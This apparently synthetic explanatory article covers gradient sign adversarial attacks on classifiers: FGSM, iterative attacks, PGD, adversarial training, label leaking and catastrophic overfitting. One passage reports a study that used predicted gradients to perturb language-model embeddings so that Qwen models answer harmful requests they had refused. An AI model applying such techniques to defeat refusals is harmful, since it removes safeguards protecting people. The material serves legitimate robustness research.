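# Gradient sign attacks on classifiers and the problem of non-differentiable preprocessing

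## Classifiers, input gradients and the attack problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. An altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Gradient sign attacks are among the simplest ways to make such inputs. The attacker calculates how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, then shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the error.

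That calculation needs a derivative from the classifier's output back to the raw input. Many systems, by design or by accident, don't provide a useful one because they first process the input with a step such as compressing an image, rounding its values or reducing a file to a list of counts. A naive gradient attack on such a system tends to fail. The failure may mean that small changes cannot fool the system, or only that the attacker had no usable direction to follow, and these two explanations are easy to confuse.

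### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function f that takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class. Researchers usually scale the pixel values to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers and f(x) is a list of ten. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual design. The network's layers produce one unbounded score z_i per class, the logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

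p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

A loss function puts a number on how wrong the output is. For classifiers the common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that f gives to the correct label y:

L = −log p_y

A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. With ten classes, the label must be correct if the loss is below 0.69, because p_y is then over one half, and must be wrong if the loss is above 2.30, because p_y is then under one tenth. Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes, so raising the loss is a good but imperfect proxy for causing an error.

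### The gradient with respect to the input

The loss depends on the network's weights θ, the image x and the label y, so papers write it as L(θ, x, y). Training adjusts θ to lower the loss over many images. An attacker instead holds θ fixed and searches for a change to the input that raises the loss, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

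Backpropagation starts at the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time towards the input. Each layer's output depends on its weights and its input, so the backward pass can produce derivatives for both. Training needs only the derivatives for the weights. Continuing the calculation through the first layer to the pixels gives the input gradient, ∇_x L, which holds, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

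Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, wrote the product out for a small two-class network. Let v_ki be the weight from input i to hidden unit k, a_k the unit's output after a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1), w_k the weight from that unit to the output, and s the final score after another sigmoid. Then

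∂s/∂x_i = s(1 − s) Σ_k w_k a_k(1 − a_k) v_ki

Each route from input i to the output contributes the product of its local slopes, and the gradient is the sum of these products. If a slope shared by all the routes is close to zero, the whole gradient is too. Here all the routes share the slope s(1 − s), which approaches zero as the score s approaches 0 or 1. A network can therefore have almost no gradient at an input just because its output there is very confident.

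### The attack as a constrained maximisation

With the weights fixed, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

while also keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. The number ε is the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the various gradient attacks as different approximate ways of solving this one problem.

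The constraint bounds the max norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single value. It does not limit how many values change. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Bounding the Euclidean norm allows a large change to a few values or a small change to all of them.

A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the [0, 1] scale. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 and the budget lets each value move by up to 8 levels either way. A stored value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Mądry and colleagues write the budget as ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write it as 0.031 and equate that with 8/256, but the difference is too small to matter.

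The Euclidean norm and the max norm can rank the same two changes differently. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Flipping one value from 0 to 1 gives a Euclidean length of only 1, but its max norm is about 32 times the 8/255 budget. Some early papers report a third quantity, the root mean square change per value, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of values. It equals ε when every value moves by exactly ε.

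None of these measures models human vision faithfully, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Sensible budgets do have a clear upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label. They use this point to criticise an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

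The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that the attacker accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class t and minimises the loss for t instead of maximising the loss for y. This is harder, and the difficulty depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Athalye and colleagues prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, because many of the classes are similar and an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one dog breed for another.

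### Where the problem came from

In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues attacked malware classifiers that labeled PDF files as legitimate or malicious by counting about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords to a malicious file but could not safely remove any. They used projected gradient descent, which steps down the gradient of the maliciousness score and returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes past it. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear classifier almost always labeled the malicious file as legitimate.

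Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same experiment because their score was nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled within a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which pulled the file towards regions dense with legitimate examples, far more of the attacks on the networks succeeded. Much of the apparent robustness had come from the search getting stuck, a problem that recurs throughout this subject.

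Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed the problem the other way round, asking for the smallest perturbation r that produces a chosen label l. Since that is hard to solve exactly, they minimised

c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l), with x + r kept between 0 and 1

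using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation, and they searched over c for the smallest change that still gave label l. On AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the root mean square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than 2 of the 255 levels.

These perturbations reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The attack was slow because each image needed a full optimisation for every value of c tried. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and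 Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient and one step.

### Measuring robustness, and training for it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal, usually counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack causes it to misclassify 600 of those. Robust accuracy is then 30% (300 of 1,000), and the success rate is 67% (600 of 900).

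Any robust accuracy measured by running an attack is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, and Carlini and Wagner describe such proofs as sound but much harder to obtain in practice. A failed attack therefore establishes very little about robustness, even though a single successful attack is enough to refute a claim of it.

Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples made against its own current weights. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the weights minimise the average of the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

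min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation in adversarial training is the attack itself, so the defence is only as good as the attack used in training. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step gradient attack with a budget of 8/255. These historical figures are an example of partial, fairly well-tested robustness at the time.

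### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure means little without a statement of what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and includes adaptive attacks, which take account of the specific defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. For defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues assume a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values the system will draw at test time.

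In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target's weights trains a substitute model, attacks that, and tries the results on the target. This works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, though the extent varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the examples made for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a root mean square of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues needed just 100 samples, labelled by querying the target, to train a substitute whose adversarial files worked nearly as well as those made with full knowledge of the target.

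Transfer attacks are much weaker than direct attacks against adversarially trained models. Mądry and colleagues reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% with a direct 7-step attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they computed it on a copy with ordinary training. The last figure is close to the accuracy on clean images, so a test using only that copy would have made the network seem nearly invulnerable.

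Substitutes are also useful when the attacker knows everything about the classifier but it has no gradient, as with decision trees. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) notes that an attacker can run the ordinary gradient method on a differentiable substitute for such a model.

### Preprocessing and the chain rule

The preprocessor, g, is whatever happens to the input before classification, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues use this notation for defences in which g cleans up the image and returns something close to the original, so that g(x) ≈ x. It also covers feature extractors, whose output may look nothing like their input. NIST names cybersecurity, finance and healthcare as fields where feature extraction before the model matters.

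Write z = g(x) for what the classifier actually receives. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the whole pipeline is

∂L/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂L/∂z_j) × (∂z_j/∂x_i)

The first factor is the classifier's gradient at z, which backpropagation computes as before. The second is the derivative of the preprocessor g. If g is smooth, the attacker can backpropagate through both, and Athalye and colleagues observe that this is often enough to defeat the defence.

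Now let g round each value to the nearest of the 256 levels. This function is flat nearly everywhere and has no derivative at the jumps. Every ∂z_j/∂x_i the attacker computes is zero, so every product in the sum is zero, and an attack that follows the sign of the gradient returns the original image unchanged. But rounding doesn't change a perturbation of 8 whole levels, and any image with whole-level values that fools f also fools f(g(x)). Rounding therefore removes the attacker's information about which direction to move in, but not the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients when a defence produces it by design.

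In other systems the derivative does not exist. A keyword count, for example, has no derivative with respect to a PDF file, because the file is not a list of continuous quantities. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the counts directly and then adding keywords to the file to match, which depends on the feature mapping being easy to invert. They warn that some mappings are not, such as those that build features from n-grams (short runs of consecutive symbols). Whether a gradient sign attack can succeed against a preprocessed classifier therefore depends on what the attacker can substitute for ∂z_j/∂x_i when the true value is zero or does not exist.

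## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM needs only one gradient because the attacker treats the loss as linear in the pixel values near the image. The attacker then solves this simpler problem exactly and tries the solution on the real network.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇_x L(θ, x, y). For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

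The attacker has no control over the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping |δ_i| ≤ ε. The budget limits each value separately, which means the attacker can maximise each product g_i δ_i on its own. The product is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and uses the whole budget, and it then equals ε|g_i|. The best perturbation and its first-order gain are therefore

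δ = ε sign(g), with a gain of ε Σ_i |g_i|

A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one. The max norm limits each pixel's change separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

Under a Euclidean budget, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. If ‖δ‖₂ may be at most r, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, δ = r g/‖g‖₂, and the gain is r‖g‖₂. For an image with only two values, gradient entries of 3 and 0.1, and a max-norm budget of 0.01, the sign step moves both values by 0.01 and raises the loss by about 0.031. A Euclidean step of the same length (0.0141) raises it by about 0.042, but it puts nearly all the movement into the first value and so exceeds the max-norm budget. Each step is optimal for its own constraint, and the two coincide when all the gradient entries have the same magnitude.

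The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label y.
2. Backpropagate to the input to get g.
3. Set x′ = x + ε sign(g).
4. Clip every value of x′ to the range from 0 to 1.

The clipped step still solves the linearised problem exactly, because it moves each value to the better end of that value's own permitted interval.

In a targeted attack towards a class t, the attacker steps down the loss for t instead:

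x′ = x − ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, t))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often took t to be the class that the network considered least likely.

### How small changes add up

Take a linear score s = Σ_i w_i x_i over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let the budget be 1/255, a single level of an ordinary image file. The gradient of s is just the list of weights, so a sign step moves the score by

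150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

Now replace the sign step with random noise that moves each value up or down by the same 1/255. The contributions mostly cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of only

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The sign step is larger by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of inputs. If s is the log-odds between two classes, a shift of 0.59 multiplies the odds by 1.8. At a budget of 8/255, the shift is 4.7, which multiplies the odds by more than 100.

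### The results of 2014

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a linear score. The loss always falls as the score for the correct class rises, so the perturbation that lowers that score most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people could still read the digits.

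Neural networks did little better. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1. That last budget is not comparable with the usual 8/255, which applies to pixels between 0 and 1, because the data had been preprocessed and had a standard deviation of about 0.5. All these networks had ordinary training and are long out of date, but the results showed at the time that a single gradient was enough to make them misclassify most images.

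### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Maxout and rectified linear units are designed to be piecewise linear because that makes them easy to train, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly where the sigmoid is close to a straight line. When such a network has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output, as in the worked example above.

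They also found that moving an image steadily along the sign direction changed the logits in visibly straight segments, and that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore seemed to fill broad regions, which would help explain why they transfer between models. When a shallow linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an attacked image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular stored points and is much less linear, agreement with the maxout network was 54.3%.

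Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument from dimension unconvincing. Adding pixels increases the effect of the perturbation, but it also increases the score that the perturbation has to overcome, so the ratio can stay the same. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier with fifty times as many inputs was no easier to fool.

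They also showed that linearity alone isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, by building a linear problem that has none. In each image the left half was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Moving an image along the gradient turned its right half grey and then the opposite colour, at which point a person would change the label too.

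#### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training data do little to constrain a classifier's behavior along a direction in which they barely vary. The boundary between two classes can therefore tilt along such a direction until it passes very close to the images, while almost every image stays on the correct side.

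In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.000001 along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images, but by their formula for nearly flat data, the distance from a typical image to the boundary falls to about 16% of its original value. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) used this effect to construct vulnerable classifiers. Adding a multiple k of a flat direction u to the weights of a 3-versus-7 classifier left its performance on natural digits unchanged, but as k increased, smaller perturbations along u were enough to fool it.

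This explains how a linear classifier can be both accurate and fragile. The mathematics covers only linear boundaries, though, so it does not show whether the boundaries of deep networks tilt in the same way.

#### Non-robust features

On a third account, the perturbation consists of real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

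In their main experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) took each training image, chose a target class t, and perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it t. They then stored the perturbed image with the label t. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set seemed mislabelled. A new network trained on this set achieved good accuracy on unmodified images with their correct labels. The perturbations were the only consistent link between the training images and their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that really do help to identify cats.

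Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many do. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. An attack that changes a real feature of the data should also affect the copies, while one that exploits a quirk of one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug, should barely affect them.

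On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while most at larger budgets used features. The bugs were also more fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, 95.1% of ordinary attacks kept their target label, compared with 3.9% of attacks built not to transfer. Of the images in the second group, 85.7% went back to their original label. The researchers used a 100-step attack throughout, so the proportions for FGSM may differ. They think that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

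#### What the evidence decides

The linear argument still explains why a sign step affects a classifier so much more than noise of the same size, but not which classifiers are vulnerable, as Tanay and Griffin's noise-and-colour problem shows. The relabelling experiment seems to avoid the usual ambiguity in this debate, since a new network could hardly learn real classes from quirks specific to another network.

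 Crawford and colleagues' results limit how far that conclusion reaches, especially at small budgets.

The accounts are also easier to combine than their titles suggest. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilting that improves accuracy somewhat, which looks much like reliance on a non-robust feature, from tilting that doesn't improve accuracy and only reflects overfitting, which looks much like a bug.

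### Where one step goes wrong

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image, then steps to the edge of the budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the loss surface curves, this direction may stop increasing the loss before the step ends. Suppose that a move of size t along the sign direction changes the loss by 10t − 500t². The loss rises until t = 0.01, where the gain is 0.05. A full step of 8/255 (about 0.031) goes well past this peak and leaves the loss about 0.18 below its original value. FGSM then returns an image that is easier to classify than the original, even though adversarial examples may well exist within the budget.

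Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet are consistent with this. They attacked Inception v3, a large image network for its time, with one-step attacks and with iterative attacks, which take many small sign steps and recompute the gradient after each. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with budgets in levels out of 255. "Least likely" marks attacks that target the least likely class.

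| Training | Attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least likely, one step | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary | Least likely, iterative | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Least likely, one step | Least likely, one step | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Least likely, one step | Least likely, iterative | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |

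Raising the budget above 2 levels made the one-step attack on the ordinary network almost no stronger, while the iterative attack kept improving. Training on one-step examples raised accuracy under the one-step attack at 8 levels from 27.2% to 74.5%, but the same kind of training left accuracy under the iterative attack at 3.0%. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that FGSM training cut their maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that result also measures resistance only to a one-step attack.

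### Label leaking

In the last row of the table, a network trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, by 88.7% to 76.6% at 8 levels. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single sign step is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to infer the label from it.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that label leaking, in which an adversarially trained network classifies adversarial images more accurately than clean ones, disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label and with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. They therefore advised against testing robustness with FGSM on the true label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

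*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this, reporting label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true label. It attributes the leaking to curvature. After one-step training, the gradients at the clean and attacked images became slightly negatively correlated for budgets between about 1 and 3 levels, so a step along the original gradient could lower the loss. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, accuracy that rises under attack when testing a defence is a sign that the attack is broken.

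### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remains attractive because FGSM needs only one extra gradient computation per batch, while a ten-step attack needs roughly ten. But partway through an apparently normal one-step training run, accuracy under multi-step attacks can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, still describes it as a central obstacle.

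*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) recorded the collapse in a small residual network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

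Over the same 100 batches, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. FGSM had stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. This unintentional case of obfuscated gradients also made a weak iterative attack ineffective. With three steps of 2/255, measured robust accuracy rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

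Several remedies date from 2020. Wong, Rice and Kolter started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget. According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast second-order attacks, this can prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps gradients aligned within the budget, which addresses the curvature problem more directly. Pan concludes that the failure keeps returning in new forms in the work that followed.

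The cause of the collapse is not agreed. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network losing features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. Pan studied the weights and found that moving in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

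Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented collapse in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed. Accuracy reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The reset did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts there too.

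### Skipping the backward pass

FGSM's remaining cost is mostly the backward pass, and Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove it. A forward pass already produces hidden states, the intermediate values inside the network. They fit a linear map from one layer's hidden state h(x) to the input gradient,

∇_x S ≈ A h(x) + b

where S is the score of the output that the attacker wants. The attack runs the network only as far as that layer, predicts the gradient, and takes the usual sign step.

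The experiments tested the method on language models, not image classifiers. Each attack perturbed the list of numbers that represents each piece of text, and succeeded if the model then answered a harmful request that it had previously refused. On Qwen3-4B, the predicted gradient raised the number of perturbations per second from 5.1 to 60.5 but lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. Successful attacks per second therefore rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%.

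The loss of strength varied a good deal. On a second set of harmful requests, success against Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22% to 4%. Repeating the step didn't help much. For Qwen3-4B, ten steps succeeded on 35.6% of the original requests with exact gradients and 3.9% with predicted gradients, probably because the prediction errors compound.

Such rough predictions work because a sign step keeps some of its gain even when many of the signs are wrong. In a related test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the correct sign for about 61% of the inputs. If all the gradient entries were equally large, the 39% with wrong signs would cancel an equal share of the correct ones, leaving 22% of the first-order gain. In the linear example with 150,528 inputs, that is a shift of 0.13, about 85 times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise.

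In the cases Ciosek and colleagues timed, fitting the predictor took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method began to save time overall after roughly 1,300 to 2,100 attacked examples. The predictor must be refitted for each model and objective. It also needs true gradients to learn from, so it can speed up attacks on a model that is already differentiable but cannot supply the missing derivative of a preprocessor.

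## Iterative gradient sign attacks

FGSM can fail on a curved loss because it uses one gradient for the whole perturbation budget. Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after every short step to correct their direction.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this attack as the basic iterative method (BIM). Most later papers call it I-FGSM. The attacker picks a step size α and a number of steps N, sets x_0 = x, and repeats the following for t = 0 to N − 1:

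1. Compute the input gradient at the current image, g = ∇_x L(θ, x_t, y).
2. Take a small sign step, x′ = x_t + α sign(g).
3. Clip every value of x′ to within ε of its value in the original image x.
4. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, and call the result x_{t+1}.

The order of the two clips doesn't matter, because the original value lies within both clipping ranges. With N = 1 and α = ε, the procedure is FGSM.

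A single step changes each value by at most α, so after N steps no value has moved further than Nα. If Nα is smaller than ε, the attack can't use the whole budget. For example, five steps of 1/255 under a budget of 8/255 only test the model at 5/255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level (1/255) and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in levels. That gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16, slightly more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget.

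The spare steps matter because when a value changes direction, its later steps cancel earlier ones. With ten steps of ε/10, a value that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 0.4ε from where it started.

A step that is too small can make an iterative attack look weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for classifiers of network security data. An earlier version had found PGD weaker than FGSM, and reviewers questioned the result. When the researchers varied the step size, the conventional value of 0.01 gave the weakest attack they tried. PGD grew steadily stronger with larger steps and was stronger than FGSM at 0.05 and above.

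Kurakin and colleagues also proposed a targeted version. The attacker finds the class y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, then steps down the loss for that class:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t − α sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y_LL)) )

where "clip" stands for both clips above. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a dog becomes, say, an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog.

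### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two values, and let a and b be the changes to them. The loss is

L(a, b) = a + 4ab − b

with a budget of 0.5 (unrealistically large, to keep the numbers simple) and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is (1 + 4b, 4a − 1), which at the unmodified image is (1, −1). FGSM therefore moves straight to (0.5, −0.5), where the loss is 0, exactly what it was at the start.

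The table follows I-FGSM from the origin and the same attack from the point (0.2, 0.1).

| Step | From (0, 0) | Loss | From (0.2, 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.16 | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.24 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.70 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.80 |
| 5 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.90 |
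| 6 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |

When the attack starts at the origin, it improves on FGSM and then alternates between two points forever. Starting at (0.2, 0.1) instead, it reaches a corner of the region the budget allows, where the loss is 1, the highest value available.

Rewriting the loss shows why:

L = 0.25 + 4(a − 0.25)(b + 0.25)

The point (0.25, −0.25) is a saddle. The loss peaks there at 0.25 along the diagonal that I-FGSM follows, but it rises in both directions perpendicular to that diagonal. When I-FGSM starts from the origin, the two gradient entries always have the same magnitude and opposite signs, so the attack never leaves the diagonal.

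Shrinking the step stops the bouncing. If the attacker halves α to 0.05 at (0.2, −0.2), the next step lands on the saddle, where the gradient is zero and the attack stops. But the loss there is only 0.25, a gain of 0.01. Step-size decay helps an attack settle on the best point nearby, but the attack needs a different starting point to get to the region where the loss can reach 1.

For this loss, about 90% of random starting points within the budget reach a loss of 1, given enough steps, and the rest oscillate around the saddle. Two independent starts both fail less than 1% of the time. Cutting the step size to 0.01 also reduces the share of bad starts to about 1%, but some paths then need about 150 steps instead of about 15. Smaller steps and more restarts are therefore, to some extent, alternative uses of the same computation.

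### Random starts and restarts

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, is I-FGSM with a random starting point inside the budget. Under the max norm, PGD's projection is the same as I-FGSM's clipping step.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps, all at the same perturbation budget. Evaluating the network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

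They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The choice of starting point therefore made little difference, unlike in the two-value example. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, though they accepted that isolated better maxima might exist.

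Restarts can still change the measured result, because one success among many starts is enough to count an image as broken. The MNIST figures from the same paper, at a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, were:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

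A random start also increases the distance a value may need to move. A value that starts at one edge of the budget is 2ε, or 0.6 here, from the other edge, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4. Some of the gain from 100 steps may come from removing that limit.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found the same effect in newer models. It reran PGD with three random starts per input on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The success rate rose, but the ranking of the two kinds of attention it compared did not change. Restarts therefore matter more for measuring absolute robustness than for ranking two similar models.

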